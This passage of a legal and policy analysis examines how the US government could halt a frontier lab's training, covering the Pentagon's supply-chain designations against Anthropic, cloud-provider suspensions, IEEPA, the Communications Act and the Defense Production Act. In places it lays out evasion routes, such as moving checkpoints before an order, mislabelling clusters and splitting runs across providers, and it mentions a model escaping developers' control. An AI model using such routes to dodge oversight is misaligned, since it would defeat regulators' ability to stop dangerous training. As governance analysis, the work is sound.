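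The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. The exclusion can extend to subcontractors and to information technology bought for those systems, but the regulations exempt equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally to its contract. Before using the power, the secretary must find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and tell Congress which ones he considered.

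The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It gives federal agencies in general a similar power over the technology they buy and defines the risk more broadly. An agency can refuse to buy from a supplier, or can direct a contractor not to use that supplier as a subcontractor on the agency's work.

Both laws therefore control what Anthropic may put into government systems. When Amazon, a Pentagon contractor, supplies Anthropic with a data center, no Anthropic product enters a Pentagon system, so the Pentagon has nothing to exclude and no subcontract to forbid. Neither law plainly lets an agency tell a contractor which private customers it may serve.

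The federal appeals court in Washington observed in an April 8 order that contractors remained free to use Claude on work for anyone other than the Pentagon (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). If contractors could still buy from Anthropic for their private business, they could presumably sell to it too.

### What the contractors did

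Amazon, Google and Microsoft all read the designation as barring Claude only from Pentagon work. They kept offering Claude to their other customers and supplying Anthropic with computing power.

Anthropic's customers were more easily alarmed. Many defense contractors whose products relied on Claude began looking for ways to drop it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them. The company estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

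Incentives probably explain the difference. A contractor that uses Claude to write software can switch to an OpenAI model at modest cost and avoid an argument with its largest customer. By cutting off Anthropic, Amazon would have lost one of its largest customers and damaged a company in which it holds a stake. The order therefore mainly affected firms that mattered little to Anthropic's ability to train models.

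Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), lawyers who advise contractors, told clients on March 2 in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* that the ban appeared to exceed § 3252 but "could be enforced informally". They could not rule out similar designations for companies that kept working with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, later said the Pentagon could enforce the ban informally by quietly declining to give new contracts to companies that disobeyed. A company that lost a contract this way might never be able to prove why.

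### The California case

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Congress assigned challenges under § 4713 to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic's other claims went to Judge Lin in San Francisco.

Lin ruled first, on March 26. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) stopped the government from enforcing Trump's order, Hegseth's contractor ban and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. She delayed its effect for a week, so the ban was formally in force for about five weeks. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude by ordinary means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

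On August 27, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. The contractor ban was the easiest part to decide, because the government conceded that no statute authorized it. The government argued that the judge should ignore Hegseth's post, since he could not have meant to issue an order he had no power to issue. Lin replied that Hegseth had stated the ban in unqualified terms, had never withdrawn it, and had ways to enforce it. At an earlier hearing, the government's lawyers had refused to agree to an injunction against the ban.

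She also ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. She read this to mean covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract negotiation. The Pentagon's only justification for the designation was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. By the time of the judgment, the government no longer disputed that Anthropic had no access to models running on military systems.

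Lin's broadest finding was that all three measures were retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. Much of the evidence came from the posts in which Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment and attacked the company's ideology and "arrogance." Michael provided more evidence by emailing Amodei on March 4 that they were "very close" to a new contract, two days after the date on his memorandum calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat. Lin also found that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand.

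A government that wanted to halt a lab for safety reasons could avoid much of this legal trouble by giving technical reasons, following the procedure and saying nothing about the lab's opinions. A claim of retaliation would then be much weaker. But the government would still have no statute authorizing a ban on private dealings, and that alone was enough to defeat Hegseth's ban.

Anthropic lost its claim, based on *Youngstown*, that Trump lacked authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin held the order unlawful as retaliation, but found that the company had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded whatever constitutional authority a president has over the agencies. A president therefore seems able to direct the government's own purchasing on a weaker legal basis than he would need to command a cloud company during a halt.

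### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the Pentagon from the start. On April 8, it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. The United States was at war with Iran, and the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against court supervision of how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

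The judges disagreed mainly over the word "manipulate". Section 4713 covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave the word a neutral meaning. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, describes their reading in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Under that reading, to manipulate something is to arrange, operate or control it skillfully, and to deny is to decline to allow. Anthropic therefore fits the definition even if its motives are good, because it controls how Claude behaves and declines to allow certain uses.

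Anthropic answered that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority thought this did not settle the matter, because the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and the Pentagon could not keep using an old version forever. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's remark that the military cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". The concern has some merit, since a restriction that begins as a contract term could later appear in how a model responds, where it would be harder to detect. But undisputed evidence before Lin showed that the Pentagon and cloud providers test every new Claude model before the military uses it, and that the Pentagon decides whether to adopt it.

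Judge Karen Henderson interpreted "manipulate" in light of the words around it, as courts often do with a vague term at the end of a list. Because the list begins with sabotage and malicious functions, she concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means, which did not include an "honest and upfront" contract restriction. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. The majority's definition does seem broad enough that a secretary could apply it to nearly any frontier lab after a disagreement over terms, since every lab controls its models' behavior through training and most restrict some uses.

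Lin's judgment and the D.C. Circuit's ruling can both stand because they concern separate decisions under separate laws. Section 3252 requires an "adversary", while § 4713 covers "any person" and adds the broad phrase about manipulation. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252, the narrower law. The Pentagon had made a similar argument on September 3, calling the two designations "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

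The two courts are harder to reconcile on why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for speaking out. The D.C. Circuit found that they excluded it for refusing a contract term. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day after the same dispute, so one of these accounts is probably wrong, or at least incomplete. The practical result is nevertheless clear enough:

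| Measure | What it restricted | Could it cut off Anthropic's computing? | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's contractor directive | Any commercial activity between military contractors and Anthropic | Yes, if contractors obeyed it literally | Unlawful, under Lin's judgment |
| Designation under § 3252 | Anthropic's products in national security systems | No | Unlawful, under Lin's judgment |
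| Designation under § 4713 | Claude in the Pentagon's systems and in contractors' work for it | No | In force; rehearing request pending |

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny reports in *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed earlier rulings for the executive.

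### What a large customer can withhold

The government acted quickly where it controlled the purchase. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform on the day of Trump's order, and several other agencies blocked Claude within a week. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude. These measures did not interrupt training, and Anthropic announced its first Mythos model on April 7. By June it had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with the § 4713 designation in force throughout.

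The government would probably need a new law before it could use contracts to deny a lab its computing. Section 889 of the defense authorization act for 2019 is a similar measure. It bars federal agencies from contracting with companies that use certain equipment from Huawei and other Chinese firms, even in work unrelated to the government. Congress allowed two years before this ban took effect. Section 889 restricts what contractors use, but a law aimed at a lab's computing would have to restrict whom they supply.

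Even under a valid law of this kind, Amazon could choose to keep serving Anthropic and give up its government contracts. Its share of the $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract is small beside the $110 billion or more that Anthropic has since committed to spend with Amazon, though Amazon has other government business to protect. A cloud company with no federal contracts could take Anthropic on as a customer without risking any. To cut the lab off reliably, the government would need the power to forbid companies from selling it cloud services.

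Purchasing pressure could be more effective against Google and SpaceX, which own most of their computers and sell to the military themselves. Lin acknowledged that the Pentagon has broad authority to choose its contractors, so officials could threaten to take their business elsewhere unless a company stopped a training run. The company could still refuse. Anthropic risked an agreement worth up to $200 million over two restrictions on how the military could use Claude, and a lab would presumably give up far more to finish its next model.

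## Ordering American cloud providers to suspend a customer

No American statute clearly lets the government order a cloud company to drop a domestic customer. Even Heim and colleagues, who want cloud companies to help enforce AI rules, acknowledged that using them to stop training runs would require additional legal authority. The technical means are much more developed than the legal ones, and Amazon has shown that it can take a customer offline in little more than a day.

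### Four jobs for a cloud company

Heim and colleagues would give cloud companies four roles. As securers, they would protect a lab's model weights from theft. As record keepers, they would log who rents their chips, how many and for how long. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and whether customers use the chips as they told regulators they would. As enforcers, they would deny or withdraw computing from customers that break the rules.

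Suppose a law required labs to notify the government before any training run above a certain size. Amazon would ask Anthropic for proof of notice before giving it access to a large cluster. It would then compare the chip-hours it billed with Anthropic's description of the run and report any mismatch. If regulators refused permission, Amazon would withhold the machines, or slow or stop a job already under way. Heim and colleagues propose letting the lab appeal.

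The checks would have to be frequent. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for one training run, which Heim and colleagues estimate would take 60,000 H100 chips about 90 days. New Carlisle, which has the equivalent of 470,000 H100s, could finish such a run in under two weeks at the same efficiency. A cloud company that reviewed its records once a month might discover the run only after it had ended.

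A halt depends mostly on cloud providers acting as enforcers, and the difficulty is stopping only the intended activity. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as "highly feasible", since providers control the hardware and already do this routinely. They think providers cannot yet block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Stopping training while allowing inference is harder than cutting off an account but easier than blocking a particular model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work.

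### Stopping the jobs and freezing the weights

If Amazon revoked Anthropic's passwords and access keys, Anthropic's staff could not start new jobs, but machines already running might not stop. Amazon's engineers would also have to shut those machines down or disconnect them. Some large customers rent "bare metal" servers and install all the software themselves, but Amazon would still control the network, and a training run spread over thousands of chips cannot continue without that network.

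An order that covered a cloud provider's machines but not the stored files might delay Anthropic's training run without ending it. Chips in a large cluster often fail, so labs regularly save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights and the other numbers needed to resume training. After an abrupt stop, Anthropic would lose only the work done since the last checkpoint. If it had a copy of that checkpoint and enough suitable chips at Google, it could resume training there.

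Those files can be moved quickly. A terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. A full checkpoint is several times larger, but a day's warning would leave ample time to send it. To keep the weights in place, Amazon would have to block outgoing traffic before Anthropic learned of the order.

Amazon would then hold files that it might be unable to read, because Amazon and Microsoft let customers keep their own encryption keys (Lu, 2025, *Compute Monitoring*). Amazon could still deny Anthropic access to the encrypted files, which is enough for a halt. Ordering Amazon to freeze the files is more sensible than ordering it to delete them. Deletion would destroy very valuable property, invite a claim for compensation, and achieve little if Anthropic had another copy.

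Suspending Anthropic's account might not stop the versions of Claude that the cloud companies themselves sell, so the order would have to cover those too.

### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis for most American sanctions. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, presidents relied solely or mainly on it in 65 of the 71 emergencies they had declared under the National Emergencies Act. IEEPA is the quickest of the available statutes, and its penalties include up to 20 years in prison. But Congress wrote it for foreign threats, so it is poorly suited to a domestic halt.

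The president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. If the worry is that a model in Indiana might escape its developers' control, the threat is domestic. Government lawyers would have to emphasize a foreign threat instead, such as Chinese spies stealing the weights or foreign hackers using the model. President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and his successors have repeatedly renewed it, so the president might not need to declare a new one. An order that relied on the existing emergency would still have to address foreign cyberattacks.

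IEEPA also applies only to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Amazon rents computers to Anthropic, and both companies are American. The government could point to foreign investors, since Singapore's and Qatar's sovereign wealth funds have invested in Anthropic and Japan's SoftBank has invested in OpenAI. The Treasury reads "any interest" to include indirect interests, and courts have accepted broad readings in terrorism cases. However, a shareholder does not ordinarily own a company's contracts. If a minority stake were enough, a president could forbid almost any transaction by a large American corporation, so a court would probably hesitate to accept that argument.

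The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) supports arguments both for and against using IEEPA to order a suspension. The Court held on February 20, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. But it listed "prohibiting transactions" among the president's powers under the Act, so an order forbidding Amazon to deal with a customer is closer to the Act's normal use than a tariff was. However, Chief Justice Roberts described those powers as means of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". Although Anthropic sells abroad, a training run at New Carlisle is hardly foreign commerce.

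Roberts also argued that, under the major questions doctrine, a president who claims a power of vast economic importance needs clear authorization from Congress, even in an emergency. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of the opinion, so it does not bind lower courts. Three other justices reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. The main dissent would have exempted foreign affairs from the doctrine, but that argument would help the government much less in defending a domestic halt.

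Congress has also excluded "information" and "informational materials" from IEEPA. Courts applied this exception when the government tried to use the Act against TikTok, the video app owned by China's ByteDance. President Trump signed an order against the app on August 6, 2020, and Commerce later announced that American companies would be barred from hosting TikTok's data starting November 12. This was very close to ordering cloud providers to suspend a customer. A federal judge in Philadelphia blocked the ban on October 30, and another in Washington blocked it in December. Both concluded that TikTok's videos were informational materials, and that the government could not restrict them indirectly by banning the services that carried them.

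TikTok had an obvious foreign owner, but with an American lab, the government has trouble satisfying both of IEEPA's limits at once. When foreigners use Claude, there is a foreign connection, but as Legion LegalTech argued in its June lawsuit, the answers they receive look like information crossing a border, which IEEPA exempts. A training run inside the country sends little information abroad, so the exemption matters less, but the government then struggles to show that IEEPA applies at all. Courts have not settled whether sending a model's weights abroad counts as exporting information, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

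### The president's wartime power over communications

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, now 47 U.S.C. § 606, allows a president to close communications facilities without showing any foreign property interest. Two of its subsections might apply to data centers.

The president can use subsection (c) in any national emergency he or she proclaims. It covers radio stations and devices that emit radio waves across a very wide range of frequencies and are "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". The Institute for Law & AI thinks "device" could arguably include most computers and servers used for AI, though it considers such a use unlikely. The argument seems even weaker than that. Notes in the U.S. Code explain that Congress amended the subsection in 1951 to deal with radio equipment that could help an enemy navigate, and the radio noise from servers is too faint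 for an aircraft to navigate by from five miles away.

Subsection (d) is more promising. If the president proclaims a state or threat of war, he may close "any facility or station for wire communication". The Act defines wire communication as sending writing, signals, pictures or sounds by wire or cable, including the equipment and services incidental to sending them. A data center that runs Claude receives questions and sends back answers by cable, so the government could argue that it qualifies. The lab would reply that the data center's purpose is computing and that transmission is incidental to it.

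The government's argument is weaker for training. Chips in a cluster constantly exchange signals by cable, but if that were enough, any office with a computer network would be a wire communication facility. Congress was thinking of telephones and telegraphs when it added the subsection in January 1942. A report to Congress on the bill cited the president's power to take over wire and radio systems during the First World War. A court might let the president close the network equipment that links a data center to the outside, which would cut off users and remote staff. It is hard to predict whether a court would go further, because none has ruled on the point.

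In 2026 a president could have cited the war with Iran to support the necessary proclamation. The power ends no later than six months after the war or threat does. It applies to facilities rather than customers, so closing a shared data center would also cut off its other customers. The president could instead put a federal department in control of the building and compensate the owner, and the department could presumably let the other customers keep using it. A company that disobeyed would ordinarily risk a fine of only $5,000, although its managers could go to prison for a year.

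| Power | Finding required | Who signs | When it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | An unusual and extraordinary threat, substantially from abroad, and a national emergency | The president, who usually leaves details to Treasury or Commerce | On signature, unless the order sets a later date |
| § 606(c), radio stations and certain devices | War, threat of war or another national emergency, and a need to act for national security or defense | The president issues the proclamation; the director of the White House science office may then act | No waiting period once the president or director issues the order |
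| § 606(d), wire facilities | A state or threat of war, and a need to act for national security and defense | As for § 606(c) | As for § 606(c) |

Both statutes therefore allow an order to be issued quickly, but a judge could block it just as quickly. The hosting ban on TikTok never took effect. Allocation orders under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing scarce supplies, might also cover computing services.

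### The customer-identification rule

If Amazon and Google suspended Anthropic, a new subsidiary or a reseller might try to rent chips on its behalf. Cloud companies would catch this more easily if they had to find out who each large customer was acting for. Banks must already do this under "know your customer" rules. The United States began creating a similar rule for cloud companies in 2021 but has apparently not finished it.

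President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Executive Order 14110 added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security combined the two requirements in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which it published on January 29 and opened to comments until April 29.

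Industry disliked the proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, complained that the proposal's definition of a cloud product could include virtually any online service where users type something in. ITIF, a technology think tank, objected in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that officials had published little about the threat in nearly a decade of declared emergency. It also questioned how the rule would add to existing efforts.

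Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting duty, but he left his own Order 13984 in place. FR Tracker's page on the proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), lists no final rule.

Even a finished rule would have been little use against an American lab. According to Heim and colleagues, the "special measures" described by the Bureau of Industry and Security would have let Commerce make cloud companies restrict access for an account or an entire country, but only where foreign customers had a demonstrated pattern of malicious cyber activity. They recommended identity checks for domestic customers who rent enough computing for a frontier model. Very few customers rent that much, so such a rule would be much narrower than the one industry opposed.

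Commerce has meanwhile taken another approach to Chinese customers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an export rule that took effect on November 19, three days after Commerce filed it. Exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center providing significant computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a license.

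The November rule shows that Commerce can restrict cloud customers almost immediately and take comments afterwards. The rule controls the chips, which avoids the disputed question of whether remote use is itself an export. But the restriction depends on where the customer is headquartered, so it does not affect Amazon's service to Anthropic.

### Asking for a suspension

A cloud company can also suspend a customer without an order. Amazon's standard customer agreement lets it suspend an account immediately on notice if the customer has broken the terms or poses a security risk. It has also allowed Amazon to end the agreement to comply with "requests of governmental entities", which need not be legally binding. Anthropic and OpenAI negotiate their own contracts and may have obtained better protection. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could add safety conditions for AI development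 to their terms.

Amazon's removal of Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, shows how quickly a cloud provider can suspend a customer. On Saturday, January 9, 2021, three days after the attack on the Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend the company's account just before midnight Pacific time on Sunday. Amazon cited posts that encouraged violence, and it had sent Parler 98 examples over the previous weeks. The site went offline on schedule, a little over a day after the notice.

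Parler sued on Monday, arguing among other things that Amazon owed it 30 days' notice. On January 21, a federal judge in Seattle refused to order Amazon to restore the service, partly because the contract appeared to permit an immediate suspension. Parler returned with a different host on February 15, five weeks after it went offline.

Shutting down a lab's few very large clusters is probably no harder than removing a busy website. The lab would find it much harder to recover, because Parler needed only ordinary servers, while Anthropic would need hundreds of thousands of scarce accelerators. Amazon gave Parler notice and promised to preserve its data and help move it elsewhere. Those terms are reasonable for a website, but offering them to a lab would defeat a halt on training.

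Parler was a minor customer of Amazon's and a public embarrassment. Anthropic is neither, so Amazon would probably want a legal order before suspending it.

Officials who threaten Amazon to make it suspend a customer risk breaking the law. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, formerly New York's chief financial regulator, had offered after a 2018 school shooting to go easy on insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this conduct, if proven, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticize a group and try to persuade companies to drop it, but they may not punish its views by coercing those companies.

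Suppose Commerce Secretary Lutnick hinted to Amazon that its export licenses would arrive sooner if it suspended Anthropic. Under *Vullo*, Anthropic's claim would depend on his reason. If he wanted to punish Anthropic for criticizing the administration, the claim would be strong. Judge Lin's finding that the Pentagon's February measures, including the contractor directive, were retaliation would help it. If he were worried about a dangerous training run and could show why, *Vullo* would probably not protect Anthropic. Anthropic might have other claims, since an official has no legal authority to coerce a company without a statute.

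Private pressure can also be difficult to prove. A month after *Vullo*, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to officials who had urged social media companies to remove posts. The plaintiffs had not adequately shown that the officials caused the removal of their posts, because the companies had their own reasons for moderating content. If Amazon announced that it had suspended Anthropic for breaking its terms of service, Anthropic might face the same problem.

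### The case for using cloud companies, and the leaks

For Anthropic and OpenAI, suspension through cloud providers has one major advantage over a direct order to the lab, which is that the people who carry it out do not work for the lab. The two labs rent most of their computing from a handful of companies. For billing, these companies can record rentals to the hour or even the second, and they also measure data leaving their clusters. An inspector could therefore check when a lab's jobs stopped and whether large files had left shortly before.

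But these companies are not neutral, since Amazon and Google profit when Anthropic grows. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider with close financial ties to a lab has an unusually strong incentive to help it file false reports. They propose inspections, whistleblower protections, licenses for providers, and perhaps limits on such partnerships. A complete suspension would be relatively easy to check, because users would notice at once that Claude had gone offline. A provider could more easily cheat on a training halt by mislabeling a training cluster.

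Google and Amazon compete with Anthropic, so they might also be too eager to cut it off. Amazon's complaint led to the June shutdown of Fable 5. The safest remedy is to let only officials decide whether a lab has broken the rules and should be cut off. They would name the customer and the activity and give the lab a quick appeal. Cloud companies could still supply evidence.

Suspending a frontier lab would cause little disruption for a cloud provider's other customers, because these labs generally use machines that they do not share. Amazon could switch off Anthropic's machines without disturbing a bank's. Everyone who uses Claude would lose access, including businesses that have built products on it, as happened with Fable 5 in June. A government could reduce the damage by suspending only training clusters, but it would have to accept a greater risk that some training would continue on clusters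 labelled for other uses.

That narrower order would also raise more serious privacy problems, because the government would need to know more about what the customer is doing. Lu argues that the government can probably require cloud companies to report routine figures such as processing power and training time. Making them look inside a customer's encrypted files might be an unconstitutional search, and making them write tools to break the encryption might be compelled speech. Suspending the entire account avoids both problems because nobody has to read the customer's files.

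A lab could respond by splitting its work among providers that had not received the order. Ansari notes that identity checks at each provider would not prevent this unless the providers compared records. Heim and colleagues suggest a secure way to share those records. They also point out that frontier training runs grow so quickly that a lab trying to keep each piece below a well-chosen size limit might need more than ten large providers. Their point about growth applies to labs secretly evading a size limit. A halt aimed at a named lab is simpler, since every major provider could receive the same order on the same day.

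Foreign providers are harder to deal with. Heim and colleagues want an international body similar to the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates national rules against money laundering, but setting one up would take years. In the short term, an IEEPA order could cover American companies' data centers abroad, if the order were valid. Commerce could also forbid the lab to export its weights, probably by another "is informed" letter, since the November rule deleted the export classification for them. Even if the weights got out, few foreign companies could quickly offer a cluster as large as New Carlisle.

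This route is mostly unavailable for Google, Meta and SpaceX because they largely own their computers. Government inspectors could check whether such a company had obeyed, as Heim and colleagues suggest, but the order would go to the same executives who run the lab.

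## Stopping chip deliveries inside the United States

The export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June cannot stop Nvidia from delivering accelerators to a data center in Texas. They apply when a chip leaves the United States or moves around abroad. The deemed-export rule does not apply either, because it covers technology and source code rather than hardware. Commerce would need a law about domestic commerce to block the Texas delivery, although it could block a shipment to Malaysia the same day with an "is informed" letter.

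The main candidate for legal authority to stop chip deliveries is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February to use it to make Anthropic provide Claude on the Pentagon's terms. A chip cutoff would instead use the act to keep a product from its buyer.

### Priority orders and allocation orders

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers in Title I of the Act. Under the priority power, the government can place an order that a company must fill before its other orders, and the Pentagon does this regularly. A company may normally refuse such an order for something it does not supply, but Nvidia could hardly use that exception for its own chips.

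The government could use priority orders to keep chips from a lab only by buying them first. At an illustrative $30,000 each, buying 100,000 accelerators a month would cost $3 billion a month, and officials would have to explain why national defense required them. Smith (2026), in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, also reports that the current stopgap budget law bars agencies from starting projects that had no funding in fiscal 2026.

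The Institute for Law & AI suggests a variation in which the government orders unlicensed labs to put other work ahead of frontier development. For example, a large enough contract to search federal software for security flaws might occupy machines that would otherwise train a new model. The government would have to find enough of this work and pay for it.

The allocation power is better suited to a cutoff. It lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for the national defense. Commerce's regulations provide for directives, orders that can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, divert materials from one purpose to another, or stop using selected materials or facilities. Commerce could therefore direct Nvidia not to ship accelerators to a particular lab or to the cloud companies that serve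 it.

Under this wording, Commerce could also forbid a lab from using the chips it already has. That would stop training at once, which interrupting deliveries cannot do. But Commerce could not confiscate the chips under the Act. Congress let the original Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending.

### Using a supply law to deny supplies

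One objection to using the Defense Production Act to stop chip deliveries is that Congress wrote it to get goods made and delivered. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that the Act's text and history limit it to making essential goods available for national defense. The brief criticizes President Biden for using the Act to require reports from AI companies, and President Trump for using it to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic. On that reading, a ban on deliveries would surely exceed the Act too.

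The Institute for Law & AI considers it legally dubious to claim that the Defense Production Act is about production and not restriction, though it was defending Biden's reporting rule, which restricted very little. It also notes that the Act defines national defense broadly. Official guidance allows the Title I powers to be used against terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters, and a dangerous AI model might contribute to any of these. The Institute says Commerce could in theory allocate chips only to companies that met licensing requirements, but calls this unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely.

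There are few precedents to settle the matter. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that the government had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Baker described its wording as the kind that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the power in April 2020 to keep certain masks and gloves for Americans by stopping companies from exporting them without its approval, although the Institute thinks nobody has used it since the Cold War.

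That is probably the limit of what a court would easily accept. Any allocation leaves someone with less, and the regulations expressly provide for orders to stop production, but withholding supplies from one user normally frees them for a use the government considers more important. Commerce could make that argument if it diverted Anthropic's chips to the military or to companies repairing vulnerable software. But an order meant to stop everyone from training frontier models would not free the chips for a more important use, and it would look much more like an AI licensing law that Congress has not passed. The regulations also make such an order harder to defend, because they reserve allocation for cases in which priority orders cannot meet defense needs or would badly disrupt the civilian economy.

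Rozenshtein thinks the major questions doctrine makes ambitious uses of the Act harder to defend, although he accepts that Congress clearly authorized some compulsion under it. His main uncertainty about Hegseth's threat was whether the government could force Anthropic to provide a new product. A chip cutoff avoids that problem because it would not require Nvidia to make anything.

### The finding, the penalty and the expiry date

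Under the U.S. Code, the president may not use Title I to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" without finding that two conditions are met. First, the material must be scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. Second, there must be no other way to meet defense needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. AI chips may meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because the military needs a small share of the world's accelerators and can get them with priority orders.

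An order against one lab might not count as controlling "general distribution", so it might not need a finding. But a lab can easily get around such a narrow order. Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy most of the chips that Anthropic uses, and each could move machines to Anthropic from other customers, then replace them with new ones. To prevent this, Commerce would have to restrict deliveries to all the large cloud companies, which looks like controlling general distribution. Under a rule reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website for importers, the commerce secretary would then have to send the finding to the president through two White House advisers. In an emergency this might take only days.

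The criminal penalty for willful disobedience is a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is less than the price of one accelerator, but executives would not want to risk prison. The government can also ask a judge for an injunction. Rozenshtein thinks a company would most likely comply under protest and seek a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days. Chip suppliers such as Nvidia have a further reason to comply, because the Act protects companies from damages for breaking a contract in order to obey, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

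The Act is in force on December 5, 2026, but most of its powers, including Title I, will expire on December 11 unless Congress extends them again. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, and for most of a year from October 1990. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) describes how Congress, after the 2025 lapse, moved the expiration date from January 30 to September 30, 2026. A single sentence in the stopgap budget law then changed it to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026).

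In April the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a longer extension, a bill that would renew the Act until September 2031. By mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the House bill would also restrict the president's use of the priority powers in Title I to addressing a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A president can declare a national emergency with a signature, so this limit would not delay a determined president for long, but it would give judges another condition to check.

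### The gold mines

The American government once used allocation powers to close an industry, as the Supreme Court described in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958).

In 1942 the United States needed copper and other metals for the war, but its copper mines were short of machinery and skilled miners. Gold had little military use, so the War Production Board, which directed wartime industry, first took away the gold mines' priority for equipment and supplies. This made it hard for them to replace worn machinery, but many kept digging with what they had.

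On October 8, 1942, the Board issued Limitation Order L-208. It gave the owners of nonessential gold mines seven days to stop opening up new ore and sixty days to stop all work except the maintenance needed to keep the mines safe and in repair. Some very small mines could continue at low output. The Board hoped the miners would move to copper mines. It lifted the order in mid-1945.

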